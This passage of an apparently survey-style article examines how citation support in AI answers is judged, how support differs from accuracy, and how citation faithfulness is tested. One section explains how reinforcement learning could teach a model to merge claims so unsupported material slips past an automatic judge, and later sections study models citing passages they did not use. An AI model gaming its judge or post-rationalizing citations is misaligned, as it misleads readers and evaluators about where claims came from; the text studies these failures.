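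Automatic judges score much higher on benchmarks with clear-cut labels. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 3,396 claims about decisions of New York's highest court, each labelled as supported, refuted or not found in the decision. The best models reached 97% accuracy. But the benchmark has no label for partial support, so it leaves out the cases that cause the most trouble elsewhere. Models still accepted some unsupported claims when they had the full text, and they found missing support harder to detect than contradiction. This makes sense because one conflicting sentence is enough to establish a contradiction, while confirming that support is missing requires checking the whole document.

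The supported examples in a benchmark can also be too easy. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026), every supported answer was an exact copy of the reference text. Every judge design scored between 0.94 and 1.00 on these answers, so only the partial and unsupported examples could be used to distinguish the designs.

Judging smaller units can avoid arguments about partial support. Cattan and colleagues break sentences into question-answer pairs, so "the man died of measles" becomes "Who died? A man" and "How did someone die? From measles". A source that confirms the death but not its cause supports only the first pair. On a set of news summaries, annotators who judged these pairs agreed with a kappa of 0.72, compared with 0.35 for earlier annotators who had marked unsupported words in summaries from the same set. Changing the unit also changes the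 score. One summary scored 7 out of 12 on question-answer pairs and 1 out of 5 on larger claims.

### Instructions and inputs

In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a research agent with a reward that includes a support score. They prompt the judge to rate a statement "Fully supported" if most of its information is in the cited snippet, and "Partially supported" if more than half is. These definitions overlap, but the first also describes the matching parts of the statement and snippet as "almost identical", which may make some judges stricter.

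In the lighthouse answer, Passage C supports two of the three parts of claim 4, the closure and the year, but not the motive. If the judge gives full support to any claim that is mostly supported, the invented motive no longer lowers the answer's score, which rises from 0.60 to 0.80 under the strictest formula.

The prompt in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a study of medical answers that cite word-for-word quotes, is much stricter. If the quote contradicts even one point, the verdict is "contradicted", whatever else the quote supports. When the judge can't decide between two verdicts, it must choose the one that gives less credit. The judge also sees the user's question, but may use it only to identify whom or what the claim is about, not as evidence. Seeing the question would help with answers about the wrong company, like those Gibba and colleagues found.

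The same prompt forbids outside knowledge. Taken literally, that is too strict, because almost every inference needs some. Cattan and colleagues' rule is more careful: background knowledge may help the source establish a claim but must not establish it alone. For example, a source that says boiling water spilled on Max's hand supports the claim that the water was hotter than 80 degrees Celsius, but not the claim that water boils at 100 degrees Celsius, because a reader would know that without the source.

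Thakur and colleagues suspect that some of their human judges marked claims as supported because they remembered the facts. A language model has far more facts in memory, so the risk is probably greater. The errors that Demir and Canbaz found don't show whether it is, because a model may pass an unsupported claim either because it remembers the fact or because it misread the text. A better test would pair true, well-known claims with passages that don't support them, then compare the results with those for obscure claims.

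Judges also make mistakes when they don't receive all the evidence. Most of the classifiers in Zhang and colleagues' study accepted at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), while many cited web pages had thousands of words. A classifier that received only the start of a page would reject any claim whose support came later, so Zhang and colleagues split the pages into chunks of at most 150 words and scored each chunk. This fixes most cases, but not claims that depend on two distant parts of a page. These errors most affect systems that cite long documents.

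### When the judge changes the comparison

In the pilot study *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (November 2026), Mohammadi gave models three-part questions with material that often covered only some of the parts. A good answer uses the material to address the parts it covers and makes no claim about the others.

Mohammadi labelled 20 responses by hand for whether they contained any unsupported claim, then scored them with Ragas. Ragas scored all 20 below 1, meaning that it found unsupported material in each, including five that Mohammadi had judged clean. No other threshold separated the clean responses from the rest. Ragas treats anything the context doesn't state as unsupported, so it penalised advice, arithmetic on supplied figures and even "I don't have that information". Mohammadi's own judge agreed with the hand labels on 19 of the 20, though Mohammadi wrote both the rubric and the labels.

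The choice of judge also affected which model looked better. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, Haiku 4.5 itself handled 54% of the question parts correctly and Llama 3.1 8B handled 44%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from 1 to 19 percentage points. Mohammadi then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 judge the same responses. Haiku's score fell to 30% and Llama's to 32%, and the interval for the difference (Haiku minus Llama) ran from −11 to 8 points, so the models were no longer distinguishable.

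Sonnet was a stricter judge than Haiku of both models' answers. Among the parts that the material covered, Sonnet found an added unsupported claim in 56% of Haiku's answers, compared with 25% when Haiku was the judge. For Llama's answers, the figures were 41% and 26%. The gap may be larger for Haiku's answers because Haiku favoured its own writing or because the two models write differently, and these explanations can't be distinguished with Mohammadi's data.

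The hardest cases were answers that claimed slightly more than the source, such as a flat "no" where the source says that "many job sites prohibit bots". When Mohammadi added a verdict for answers that were correct except for an unsupported detail, agreement between the judge and the hand labels fell from a kappa of 0.89 to 0.45. Of the 12 disagreements, five were Mohammadi's own errors, three were clear misses by the judge and four were borderline.

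This is a very small study. One person wrote its 30 cases and did all the labelling, it tested two models, and both judges came from the same company. The first interval barely excluded zero. The study shows that changing the judge can remove a difference between models, but provides little evidence of how often that happens.

### CiteEval's objections

Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that entailment is the wrong test of a citation, even with a perfect judge, partly because the judge is given only the cited passages. A science-fiction script that explains inertia correctly would get full marks, even if the search had also returned a physics textbook. A citation that partly supports a claim can get no credit for precision, even when it is the best source available.

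They also object that many sentences don't come from the retrieved passages. Some restate the question, some follow from earlier sentences, and some come from the model's memory. Finally, a scale with two or three levels can't distinguish a redundant citation from a misleading one.

CiteEval's alternative shows annotators the question, the whole answer and every retrieved passage. They first decide where each sentence in the answer came from. If it came from the passages, they list the citations they would add or delete, with reasons, and rate the existing citations from 1 to 5. CiteEval-Auto has GPT-4o follow the same steps. It combines GPT-4o's rating with a second rating from a regression that estimates how much each type of edit should lower the score.

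On 1,000 answers, CiteEval-Auto's ratings of individual statements had a correlation of 0.73 with human ratings, compared with 0.41 for AutoAIS recall. Much of that gain may come from a stronger model, since an existing support measure that also used GPT-4o reached 0.61. CiteEval-Auto also has an advantage because the human raters followed the CiteEval guidelines it was built on.

CiteEval seems better as a measure of overall citation quality than as a replacement for the support score. It rewards credible sources, while the support score treats the evidence as true. More seriously, it leaves out sentences that come entirely from the model's memory, so uncited facts like the museum claim would not lower a system's score.

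Xu and colleagues identify a similar fault in another metric, LQAC, which gives the top score to statements that need no citation. They suggest this is why LongCite, a pair of models fine-tuned to cite, did so well on it. LongCite's long answers can contain many such statements. On CiteEval-Auto, the two LongCite models scored about 0.56, while GPT-4o scored 0.90.

### Errors that a model can learn to exploit

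Some judge errors are close to random, in that they don't depend on anything the answering model controls. If $a$ and $b$ are the same for two systems, then by the formula above, a true difference of $D$ between them is measured as $(a+b-1)D$. With AttrScore-3B's error rates on SciFact, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 4.4. The systems stay in the same order, and scoring more claims makes the smaller gap easier to detect.

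Other errors depend on how the model being judged writes. Two examples are GPT-4o's tendency to miss the ends of sentences and a rubric that passes a claim when most of it has support. During reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds more likely. If a way of writing reliably gets unsupported material past the judge, training will favour it even if nobody intended that. Scoring more claims doesn't help, because after this training the judge rejects a smaller share of the model's unsupported claims.

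Zhu and colleagues treat each stretch of text inside a citation tag as one claim, so the model's placement of tags determines where a claim begins and ends. Suppose the model merged three claims from the lighthouse answer into "The tower, which builders finished in 1871, is 31 metres tall and now houses a small museum", citing Passage A. Two of the three parts have support, so a judge that requires support for only most of a claim could pass the whole sentence. The answer would then go from four passes out of five to three out of three, even though the museum claim would still be unsupported. The rubric allows this, but that doesn't show that their agent learned to do it, and citation quality makes up only a fifth of the agent's reward.

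Goo and colleagues offer a way to limit how many unsupported citations get past an imperfect judge. They collect $n$ citations that people have labelled as unsupported, sort them by the judge's score from lowest to highest, and set the threshold at the score in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the share of unsupported citations they are willing to miss. With 99 labelled examples and $\alpha = 0.10$, $k$ is 90. Flagging every citation that scores at or below the 90th example then catches a new unsupported citation with a probability of at least 90%, though it also flags some good ones.

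The guarantee holds only if the new unsupported citations are like the labelled ones. Training against the judge could break that condition, because it rewards unsupported claims that score above the threshold. Anyone who trained a model this way would need to label a new sample of its answers by hand and set the threshold again.

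## How does support differ from accuracy?

Even a perfect judge of support would pass some false claims, because support takes the evidence as true. Accuracy depends on the facts or, in practice, on a reference answer that somebody has checked. A claim can have either property without the other:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | People use all of their brain, citing an article that debunks the 10% myth | Red Bull gives you wings, citing a page about the company's slogan |
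| Unsupported | This morning's temperature, citing a weather page that has since changed | A hall of fame has no record of inducting Yo-Yo Ma, citing its own list, which includes him |

The supported answers in the table come from GopherCite, a DeepMind system that Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) describe in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*. The unsupported ones come from Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results.

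### How each combination arises

An answer is usually both true and supported when someone has published the truth and the model has found it and read it correctly. GopherCite could support its answer about the brain because the myth that people use only 10% of their brains is popular enough for others to write articles debunking it.

True claims often lack support because the model answers from memory and cites either nothing or a page on the same subject that doesn't contain the fact. The evidence can also change. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) found in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that weather overviews took their figures from Google's live data but cited forecast pages. By the time the researchers saved those pages, often hours or days later, the forecasts had changed, so correct figures counted as unsupported. Other true claims are hard to support with a short quotation. Menick and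 colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which would need a list of every president's occupations to support it.

A false claim can be supported if its source is wrong. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes a test by Thomas Germain, co-host of a BBC podcast. He published a blog post that ranked him first at an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota. A day later, Google named him first among hot-dog-eating tech journalists and mentioned the made-up win.

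A source can also be out of date. A 1960 guidebook that describes the Carrow Point lighthouse as working supports the claim that the lighthouse is working today, unless the judge takes the date into account. Or the source may not be meant literally, like the Red Bull slogan.

Claims that are both false and unsupported often come from misreading a good source, as with Yo-Yo Ma. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* mentions a similar case. When asked which river runs west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism website but named the Neuse River instead of the Little River.

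Some cases are hard to place in the table. Google gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened in 1986. Google cited a Facebook page with no date, a travel blog with inexact information, and a Wikipedia page that gave both years. A judge looking for any sentence that states 1987 would pass the claim. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery would fail it, because they count a claim as unsupported if the cited pages conflict.

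### GopherCite's two scores

In the evaluation of GopherCite, a system now mainly of historical interest, people rated the same answers for both support and truth, so the two can be compared directly. The system searched Google and gave the pages it found to a language model with 280 billion parameters. The model wrote a short answer and quoted a passage word for word as evidence. In this test it wrote 16 candidate answers per question, and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picked one.

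The questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark designed to elicit common misconceptions from models. To rate support, people saw each answer with its quote and judged whether the answer was a plausible reply and whether the quote supported it. To rate truth, they saw the answer without the quote, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers, and judged whether it was literally true and informative.

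People rated 59.3% of the answers as supported and plausible, but only 22.4% as truthful and 22.2% as both truthful and informative. At least 36.9% of the answers (59.3 minus 22.4) were therefore supported and plausible but untruthful, even if every truthful answer was also supported and plausible.

GopherCite answered "wings" when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you. When asked what firemen do to houses that contain controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Both answers pass the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. The second passes because firemen do burn such houses according to the quoted description, but it is false as stated because it doesn't mention the novel. Adding "in *Fahrenheit 451*" would have made it true, with the same quote as evidence.

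The instructions told raters not to mark an answer as supported if they knew it was false. The raters' comments suggest that they knew these answers weren't literally true but marked them as supported anyway. Menick and colleagues think more attention to such cases would reduce the problem, but they also see a deeper problem in the task itself. If no page states that Red Bull can't give people wings, a system that has to quote a source can't support the true answer, but it can quote the slogan to support the false one.

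Citing evidence did not make the model much more truthful overall. The original language model, answering without citations, was both truthful and informative 21.2% of the time. It was truthful 31.0% of the time, more often than GopherCite, but informative 82.2% of the time, compared with 96.9% for GopherCite. Some of the difference in truthfulness probably comes from GopherCite's training to always answer directly, since TruthfulQA counts a refusal to answer as truthful.

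These figures show that people can give the same answers a high score for support and a low one for truth. But TruthfulQA was built to be difficult in this way, so the figures don't measure how often supported falsehoods occur on ordinary questions. Current models are also far more capable than the ones tested.

### One in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews

Petrova reported on the news site PsyPost that about one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacked support in the cited sources (*Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, 2 November 2026). The figure comes from a study by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, published in May, which did not measure accuracy.

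The researchers ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026 and got 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into claims and check each claim against the text of all the pages its overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% failed: 7.0% didn't appear on any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for 1.4% the cited pages disagreed with each other.

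The study labels claims "incorrect" if they contradicted a cited page, but these claims were not necessarily false. Some were weather figures that were right when Google gave them. The 89.0% of claims that passed may also include falsehoods repeated from the cited pages, so we can't tell from the results whether more or less than 89% of the claims were true.

The 11.0% is also somewhat uncertain as a measure of support. The researchers didn't collect text from social media or video sites, which many overviews cited. If those pages supported every absent or contradicted claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Two human annotators checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, and their final labels matched 98 of them.

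### Scoring both properties on the same answers

The AI startup Oumi measured both the accuracy and the support of AI Overviews at the request of The New York Times (*Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). The study used 4,326 questions from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 judged whether each overview answered the question correctly, and Oumi's model, HallOumi++, judged whether the cited sources supported the overview's claims.

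Oumi ran the test in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, but support fell among the correct overviews, where the share with at least one unsupported claim rose from 37% to 56%. These figures imply that the share of all overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to 40%, close to the 39% that Oumi reports for the second round.

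Accuracy covers only the fact the question asked for, while support covers every claim in the overview. An overview that gives the right date and adds one unsupported detail counts as correct but not fully supported, even if its sources confirm the date. The 56% therefore probably overstates how often a reader couldn't verify the answer itself. The share could also rise just because overviews got longer, since each extra claim might be unsupported.

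A Google spokesperson objected that SimpleQA contains errors and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that the benchmark's questions are unusually hard because its developers kept only those that at least one model had got wrong. Oumi replies that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA and on Google's own checked version are within about 3% of each other. These objections matter more for the level of accuracy than for the change between rounds, since both rounds used the same benchmark. Oumi has a commercial interest in the result because it sells tools for building judges like HallOumi.

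In Oumi's February test, the cited sources supported 67% of claims, compared with 89% in Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery's study. Much of this gap could come from the evidence each judge received. Oumi's judge received only the passages that the overview's links highlighted, along with page titles and addresses, while the other study's judge received whole pages. The two studies also used different questions and judges.

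Other systems show gaps between accuracy and support in both directions. *DREAM* (2026), an evaluation of agents that search the web and write long reports, compared three open-source agents. The agent with the highest factuality score, 58.15, scored only 4.78 on citation integrity, mainly because it rarely linked claims to specific sources. Its reports may have contained many true claims, but they gave readers little help in checking them.

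*ProvenAI* (Faizan and Alharthi, 2026) reports the reverse for a small model, Qwen2.5-3B. On 7,405 questions that require combining facts from several documents, its answers were 53.5% accurate, while its citations scored 71.6%. The result shows that a model can cite the right documents and still get the answer wrong. But the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because the citation score only compares the titles of the cited documents with a fixed list, and the accuracy score counts some correct answers as wrong because of their wording.

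Accuracy and citation scores can also be close, though different claims may have passed each test. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), the best system on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks, scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy.

### Why neither score can replace the other

The relation between the two scores can be written as

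$$\text{accuracy} = s\,t_s + (1-s)\,t_u$$

where accuracy is the share of all claims that are true and $s$ is the support score. Among supported claims, $t_s$ is the share that are true, and $t_u$ is the same share among unsupported claims. Suppose a system supports 80% of its claims, and 95% of the supported claims and 70% of the others are true. Its accuracy is 90%. If it then starts using less reliable sources that cover more of its claims, $s$ might rise to 95% while $t_s$ falls to 85%. The support score would be 15 points higher, but accuracy would fall to about 84%.

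Estimating accuracy from support therefore requires knowing how reliable the sources are and how good the model's memory is. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence about the sources, using answers from ten search-based models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. For each of 761,495 citations, a language model judged whether the sentence matched its source and whether that type of source suited the subject. A personal blog might suit a cooking question, for example, but not a medical one.

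In 30.6% of citations, the sentence misrepresented its source, and in 27.1% the source was unsuitable. The type of source was the only failure in 19.8% of citations, which would therefore have passed a check for support alone. Claude Haiku misrepresented its sources least often, in 12.3% of citations, but 30.1% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. GPT-5 misrepresented its sources in 42.3% of citations, while 8.0% of its citations were to unsuitable sources. These figures don't measure accuracy, because an unsuitable source can still be right. But they suggest that ranking models by support could favour some that rely on weaker sources.

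Better sources alone would not fix poor support, because a model can misread a reliable page as easily as an unreliable one. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found almost no correlation (about 0.045) between the quality of an overview's sources and how well those sources supported its claims.

### When to use each measure

Accuracy is the better measure when the questions have reliable reference answers and people will act on what the system tells them. Someone planning to visit the lighthouse museum needs it to exist, even if the answer cites a source that says it does. An accuracy score also catches errors that the system copied from its sources, which a support score would count as successes.

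Support is the better measure when the task is to report what a document contains. A summary of a witness statement, for example, should include the witness's mistakes and attribute them to the witness, not silently correct them. Support also matters to readers who need to check an answer. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked in the article that The Star reprinted, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

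Sometimes no reference answer exists, as with the unsolved questions in *OpenBioRQ*. A reader can still check whether a cited paper contains the finding attributed to it, and the benchmark uses this check as its main measure of citation quality.

Checking whether an answer is accurate may be impractical even when it is possible in principle. In *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), PhD-level specialists checked claims from AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers already knew the correct labels for some of these claims, which they had hidden among the rest, and the specialists got only 60.8% of them right. About four in five of the hidden claims contained planted errors, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of those, even if they also misjudged every sound claim. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% after four rounds of reviewing evidence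 from AI agents that disagreed with the existing labels. Judging whether one passage supports one claim is usually much easier than judging whether the claim is accurate.

A supported claim may not be true, and readers want the truth. Huang and colleagues argue that citation checks conflate support from a text with support from scientific consensus. A cited paper may be outdated, disputed or unrepresentative, and claims without citations may go unchecked. Rewarding a model for support can also make its answers less accurate.

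This objection is right about the goal, but support can still help readers reach it. If a claim has support, a reader who trusts the source has good reason to believe the claim, and one who doesn't knows what to investigate. This works only if somebody considers the source, but Seo and colleagues note that users rarely check the pages models cite. For those users, a supported falsehood may be worse than an uncited one because the citation makes it look more trustworthy.

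Accuracy scores also depend on sources, because people use them to write the reference answers. But the system being tested doesn't choose those sources, so it can't improve its accuracy score by finding a page that agrees with its mistake.

*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, separates the two questions by asking its judge for two verdicts on every claim. The judge must base the citation verdict only on the sources the report originally cited for the claim, but can use any evidence it is given for the fact verdict. If the judge had harbour board minutes confirming that the board closed the lighthouse to save money, claim 4 would get "supported" for fact but still only "partial" for its citation of Passage C.

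## Did the model use the evidence it cites?

Neither verdict shows whether Passage C influenced claim 4. To find out whether a model used a passage, researchers have planted words in passages, replaced facts in them or removed passages, then run the model again. All three tests reveal something about how models cite, but none can prove that a particular citation was faithful.

### Post-rationalization

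The usual example comes from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper that defined a faithful citation. Someone asks a model for the capital of Germany. Document 1 states that the capital is Berlin, and Document 2 states that Berlin has the best night-life. The model answers "Berlin" and adds a citation, which could come about in three ways:

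- The model took the answer from Document 1 and cites Document 1. This citation is faithful.
- The model already knew the answer and cites Document 1 because it agrees. The citation is correct but unfaithful.
- The model already knew the answer and cites Document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there. The citation is both unfaithful and wrong.

Wallat and colleagues call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then finds a passage to cite. A judge that checks only for support would reject the citation of Document 2 but accept both citations of Document 1. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) describes the same problem in legal reasoning, where a model can cite a real and accurate authority that its verdict doesn't depend on.

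Whether the model used the passage may not matter much to a reader who opens Document 1 and finds the answer there. It matters more when the documents change. Suppose a company shortens its refund period and updates its policy page. A model that reads the page will give the new period, while a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old one, even though both could have had perfect support scores before the update. A passage that agrees with the claim is also weaker evidence for it if the model picked the passage because it agreed, since the other passages might not.

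### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues reason that adding irrelevant text to the context should not change a model's citations if its answer stays the same. They tested this on Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer from documents:

1. The model answers a question from five Wikipedia passages and cites them.
2. The researchers copy a cited phrase from the answer and append it to a passage that the model did not cite for that phrase.
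3. The model answers the same question again, with the altered passage in its context.
4. The researchers check whether the phrase reappears and whether the model now cites the altered passage for it.

In one case, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The researchers added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage from Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. The model then cited that passage for the actor's name, along with the two it had cited before.

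| Altered passage | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the altered passage | Share of reappearances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant, but never cited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited, but for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

The paper's abstract reports that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, but the experiment measured only how often the model cited a passage that the researchers had altered. The model did so in 57% of 476 reruns, or 39% of all 702 tests. These figures don't count the model's original citations. Command R+ cited about three documents per statement, so the altered passage could be added to an otherwise sound list, as Nixon's address was.

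Wallat and colleagues also checked whether the altered passages contained enough to produce the answer. For the 273 cases behind the 57%, they gave the model only the altered passage, and the phrase reappeared in 57 cases (21%). When they gave it all the passages it had originally cited, the phrase reappeared in 111 (41%). They conclude that most altered passages did not contain the claim. But 41% is low for passages that were supposed to be the source, and they suggest that unstable generation and unfaithful original citations may both contribute. A run with no passages would have shown how often the model could produce the phrase from memory.

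### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the planting test on smaller models and added a control. Their concern was that a model might cite the altered passage even without the planted words. They therefore measure

$$\text{attributable rate} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

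where both terms are the probability that the model cites the passage in question, and the control is the same context without the planted words.

Their prompt gives the model five passages and requires exactly one citation at the end of each sentence. From each cited sentence, they take the four consecutive words with the most characters and append them to another passage. They then rerun the model, find the new sentence that best matches the old one, and check which passage it cites. They score every case, including those where the planted words don't reappear. Even when nothing was planted, the same four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers, so their reappearance is weak evidence that planting had an effect.

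In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

#### An artefact in the raw rates

The control matters most when the answer already cites the altered passage for another sentence. Suppose a researcher plants words from claim 1 of the lighthouse answer in Passage B, then counts any citation of Passage B in the new answer. The count will be high because the model was already citing Passage B for the electric lamp.

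Khan and Bhuyan found raw rates of 79% to 90% when they counted this way. The control rate, measured without planting, was 100% because they had chosen only passages that the answer already cited, so the attributable rate was negative, between −10 and −21 percentage points. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from, the control rate was almost zero and the attributable rate was 11 to 20 points. Wallat and colleagues also counted only citations for the planted phrase, so this artefact doesn't explain their 55%.

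The main version of the test plants words in a retrieved passage that the answer did not cite. The control removes those words, which restores the original context, and because the model always gives the same output for the same input, the control rate is zero by construction. The control therefore can't show whether appending any four words would have changed some citations. Appending four unrelated words to a relevant passage would be a better check than the one Khan and Bhuyan ran, which swapped in a passage from a different question with nothing planted. The model cited the swapped-in passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, but a passage about something else is easy to ignore.

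#### Four models with one base

Khan and Bhuyan compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three search agents that other groups had trained from it. The groups used reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check compares the final answer with a reference. R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its search. Because all four models share one base, differences between them should come from the extra training.

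The questions came from four datasets, with about 500 questions from each. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID use Wikipedia passages, while RAGTruth uses web text. These were the attributable rates in the main version of the test:

| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
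| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Training on answer correctness produced no detectable improvement. The only statistically significant difference was a worse result for R-Search, whose rate on RAGTruth was 3.0 points above the base model's (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8). Khan and Bhuyan attribute this to the reward, which doesn't depend on citations, so the agent isn't penalized for a wrong marker. They suggest using the planting test as a penalty during training.

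The study could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more. On Natural Questions, an improvement of that size would halve the base model's rate. On RAGTruth, where the base rate was 2.9%, it was impossible. So the results make a large improvement on the Wikipedia datasets unlikely, but the study could have missed a modest one.

There are other reasons for caution. The base model has 7 billion parameters, far fewer than leading systems. The agents had learned to run their own searches over several turns, but here they got five fixed passages and had to answer in an unfamiliar format, which may be why some of them declined so often. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the base model. Khan and Bhuyan also discarded any answer in which a sentence broke the one-citation rule, leaving Search-R1 with usable answers to only 186 of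 500 QAMPARI questions. If Search-R1 skipped the questions that were hardest to cite properly, its rate looks better than it should.

The study also can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of any other fine-tuning on search data. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, where a model might attend to them more.

The base model's 14% and Command R+'s 57% can't be compared directly because Command R+ could add the altered passage to a list of citations, while Khan and Bhuyan's models had to replace one citation with another. Wallat and colleagues also left out cases where the phrase didn't reappear.

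### Does a moved citation show that the original was unfaithful?

A changed citation does not by itself show that the original citation was unfaithful. Suppose the model takes the date 1871 from Passage A and cites Passage A for claim 1. Khan and Bhuyan's rule would add the words "Builders finished the lighthouse" to the end of Passage B. On the second run, the model again takes the date from Passage A, but it cites Passage B because the wording there now matches its sentence. The new citation is wrong even though the original was faithful.

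The planting test can also make the opposite error and pass an unfaithful citation. A model that knows the date from memory might cite Passage A both times because that passage remains the best match.

Khan and Bhuyan themselves raise another objection, that once the words are in the altered passage, a model that cites it could be following the instruction to answer from the passages. The objection is more convincing for some planted phrases than for others. "Builders finished the lighthouse" contains no date, so Passage B still wouldn't support 1871. A longer phrase that included the date would arguably make the new citation correct. Reading a sample of the moved citations would show how often this happens, but they have not done so.

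Wallat and colleagues suggest that the planted words might also influence the answer by acting as hints, which would help explain why the altered passage alone sometimes brought the phrase back. The model would then be citing something it had partly used. They acknowledge that their test assumes the extra text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer.

The planting test is better evidence about how models choose citations than about any single citation. It shows that a few matching words can make a model cite a different passage from the one that contains the fact. This makes the model's other citations, including those that didn't change, less trustworthy as records of where its claims came from. But Khan and Bhuyan overstate their result when they call roughly one citation in seven unfaithful. They showed that a crude edit could change about that many on two of the four datasets.

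### Removing a passage

A more direct way to test whether a model used a passage is to remove it and see whether the answer changes. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support it. A support score measures only corroborative attribution.

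ContextCite removes random sets of sentences from the context and recalculates the probability of the statement that the model originally wrote. Let $v_i$ be 1 if sentence $i$ stays and 0 if it goes, and let $f(v)$ be the probability of the statement given the sentences that remain. ContextCite then fits

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ estimates how much sentence $i$ contributed. Most statements depend on only a few sentences, so the fitting method favours solutions in which most weights are zero. This reduces the number of runs needed. In one example, 32 runs with random removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

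This method can also find a source that the model misread. If claim 4 came from a misreading of Passage C, removing the passage should make the model less likely to produce the claim.

#### Why duplicate evidence can hide real use

Suppose a fourth passage, D, also gives 1871 as the date, and the model reads both A and D. Removing either passage doesn't change the answer, because the other still gives the date. A test that removes one passage at a time would therefore give both a score of zero, even though the model got the date from them.

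Random removal reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Imagine that the model gives the date whenever at least one copy remains and never gives it otherwise. If each copy has an even chance of removal, then keeping a particular one of $k$ copies raises the probability of the answer by

$$\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}$$

This is one half with two copies and one sixteenth with five, so the answer seems to depend less on each source as more sources agree on a fact.

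The model's memory acts as another copy of the evidence, but one that nobody can remove. If the model knows that the lighthouse was finished in 1871, it may give that date even with every passage removed. That doesn't show it ignored Passage A when the passage was present. Removing a passage tests whether the model needed it, and a model can use a passage it doesn't need.

*Cited but Unused* tested how well removing passages shows whether a claim came from the model's memory or from the passages. Across six models, removing one passage at a time gave an AUC between 0.54 and 0.67, where 0.5 is chance.

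#### ProvenAI

Faizan and Alharthi built removal into ProvenAI, their system for auditing answers. It removes each retrieved document in turn, generates a new answer and scores the document's influence as

$$\phi = 0.8\,\Delta_{\text{answer}} + 0.2\,\Delta_{\text{citations}}$$

Each $\Delta$ runs from 0, if nothing changed, to 1, if the old and new versions have nothing in common. ProvenAI compares $\phi$ with a threshold and gives each document one of four labels:

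| | Influence at or above threshold | Influence below threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cited | Used | Hallucinated citation |
| Not cited | Uncited influential | Low influence |

In the paper's worked example, the model was asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. It answered correctly and cited exactly the two documents on the benchmark's list. According to ProvenAI, however, it had used only one of them, while seven uncited documents were influential.

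This example is weaker evidence than it looks. The threshold is normally the median influence for that question, in which case at least five of the ten documents reach it. The model could cite at most two, so at least three uncited documents would then count as influential. The average influence in the example was also 0.97 out of 1, so even the cited document that fell below the threshold must have scored at least 0.65. Removing almost any document changed nearly the whole answer, which may be due more to the instability of a model with 3 billion parameters than to its sources.

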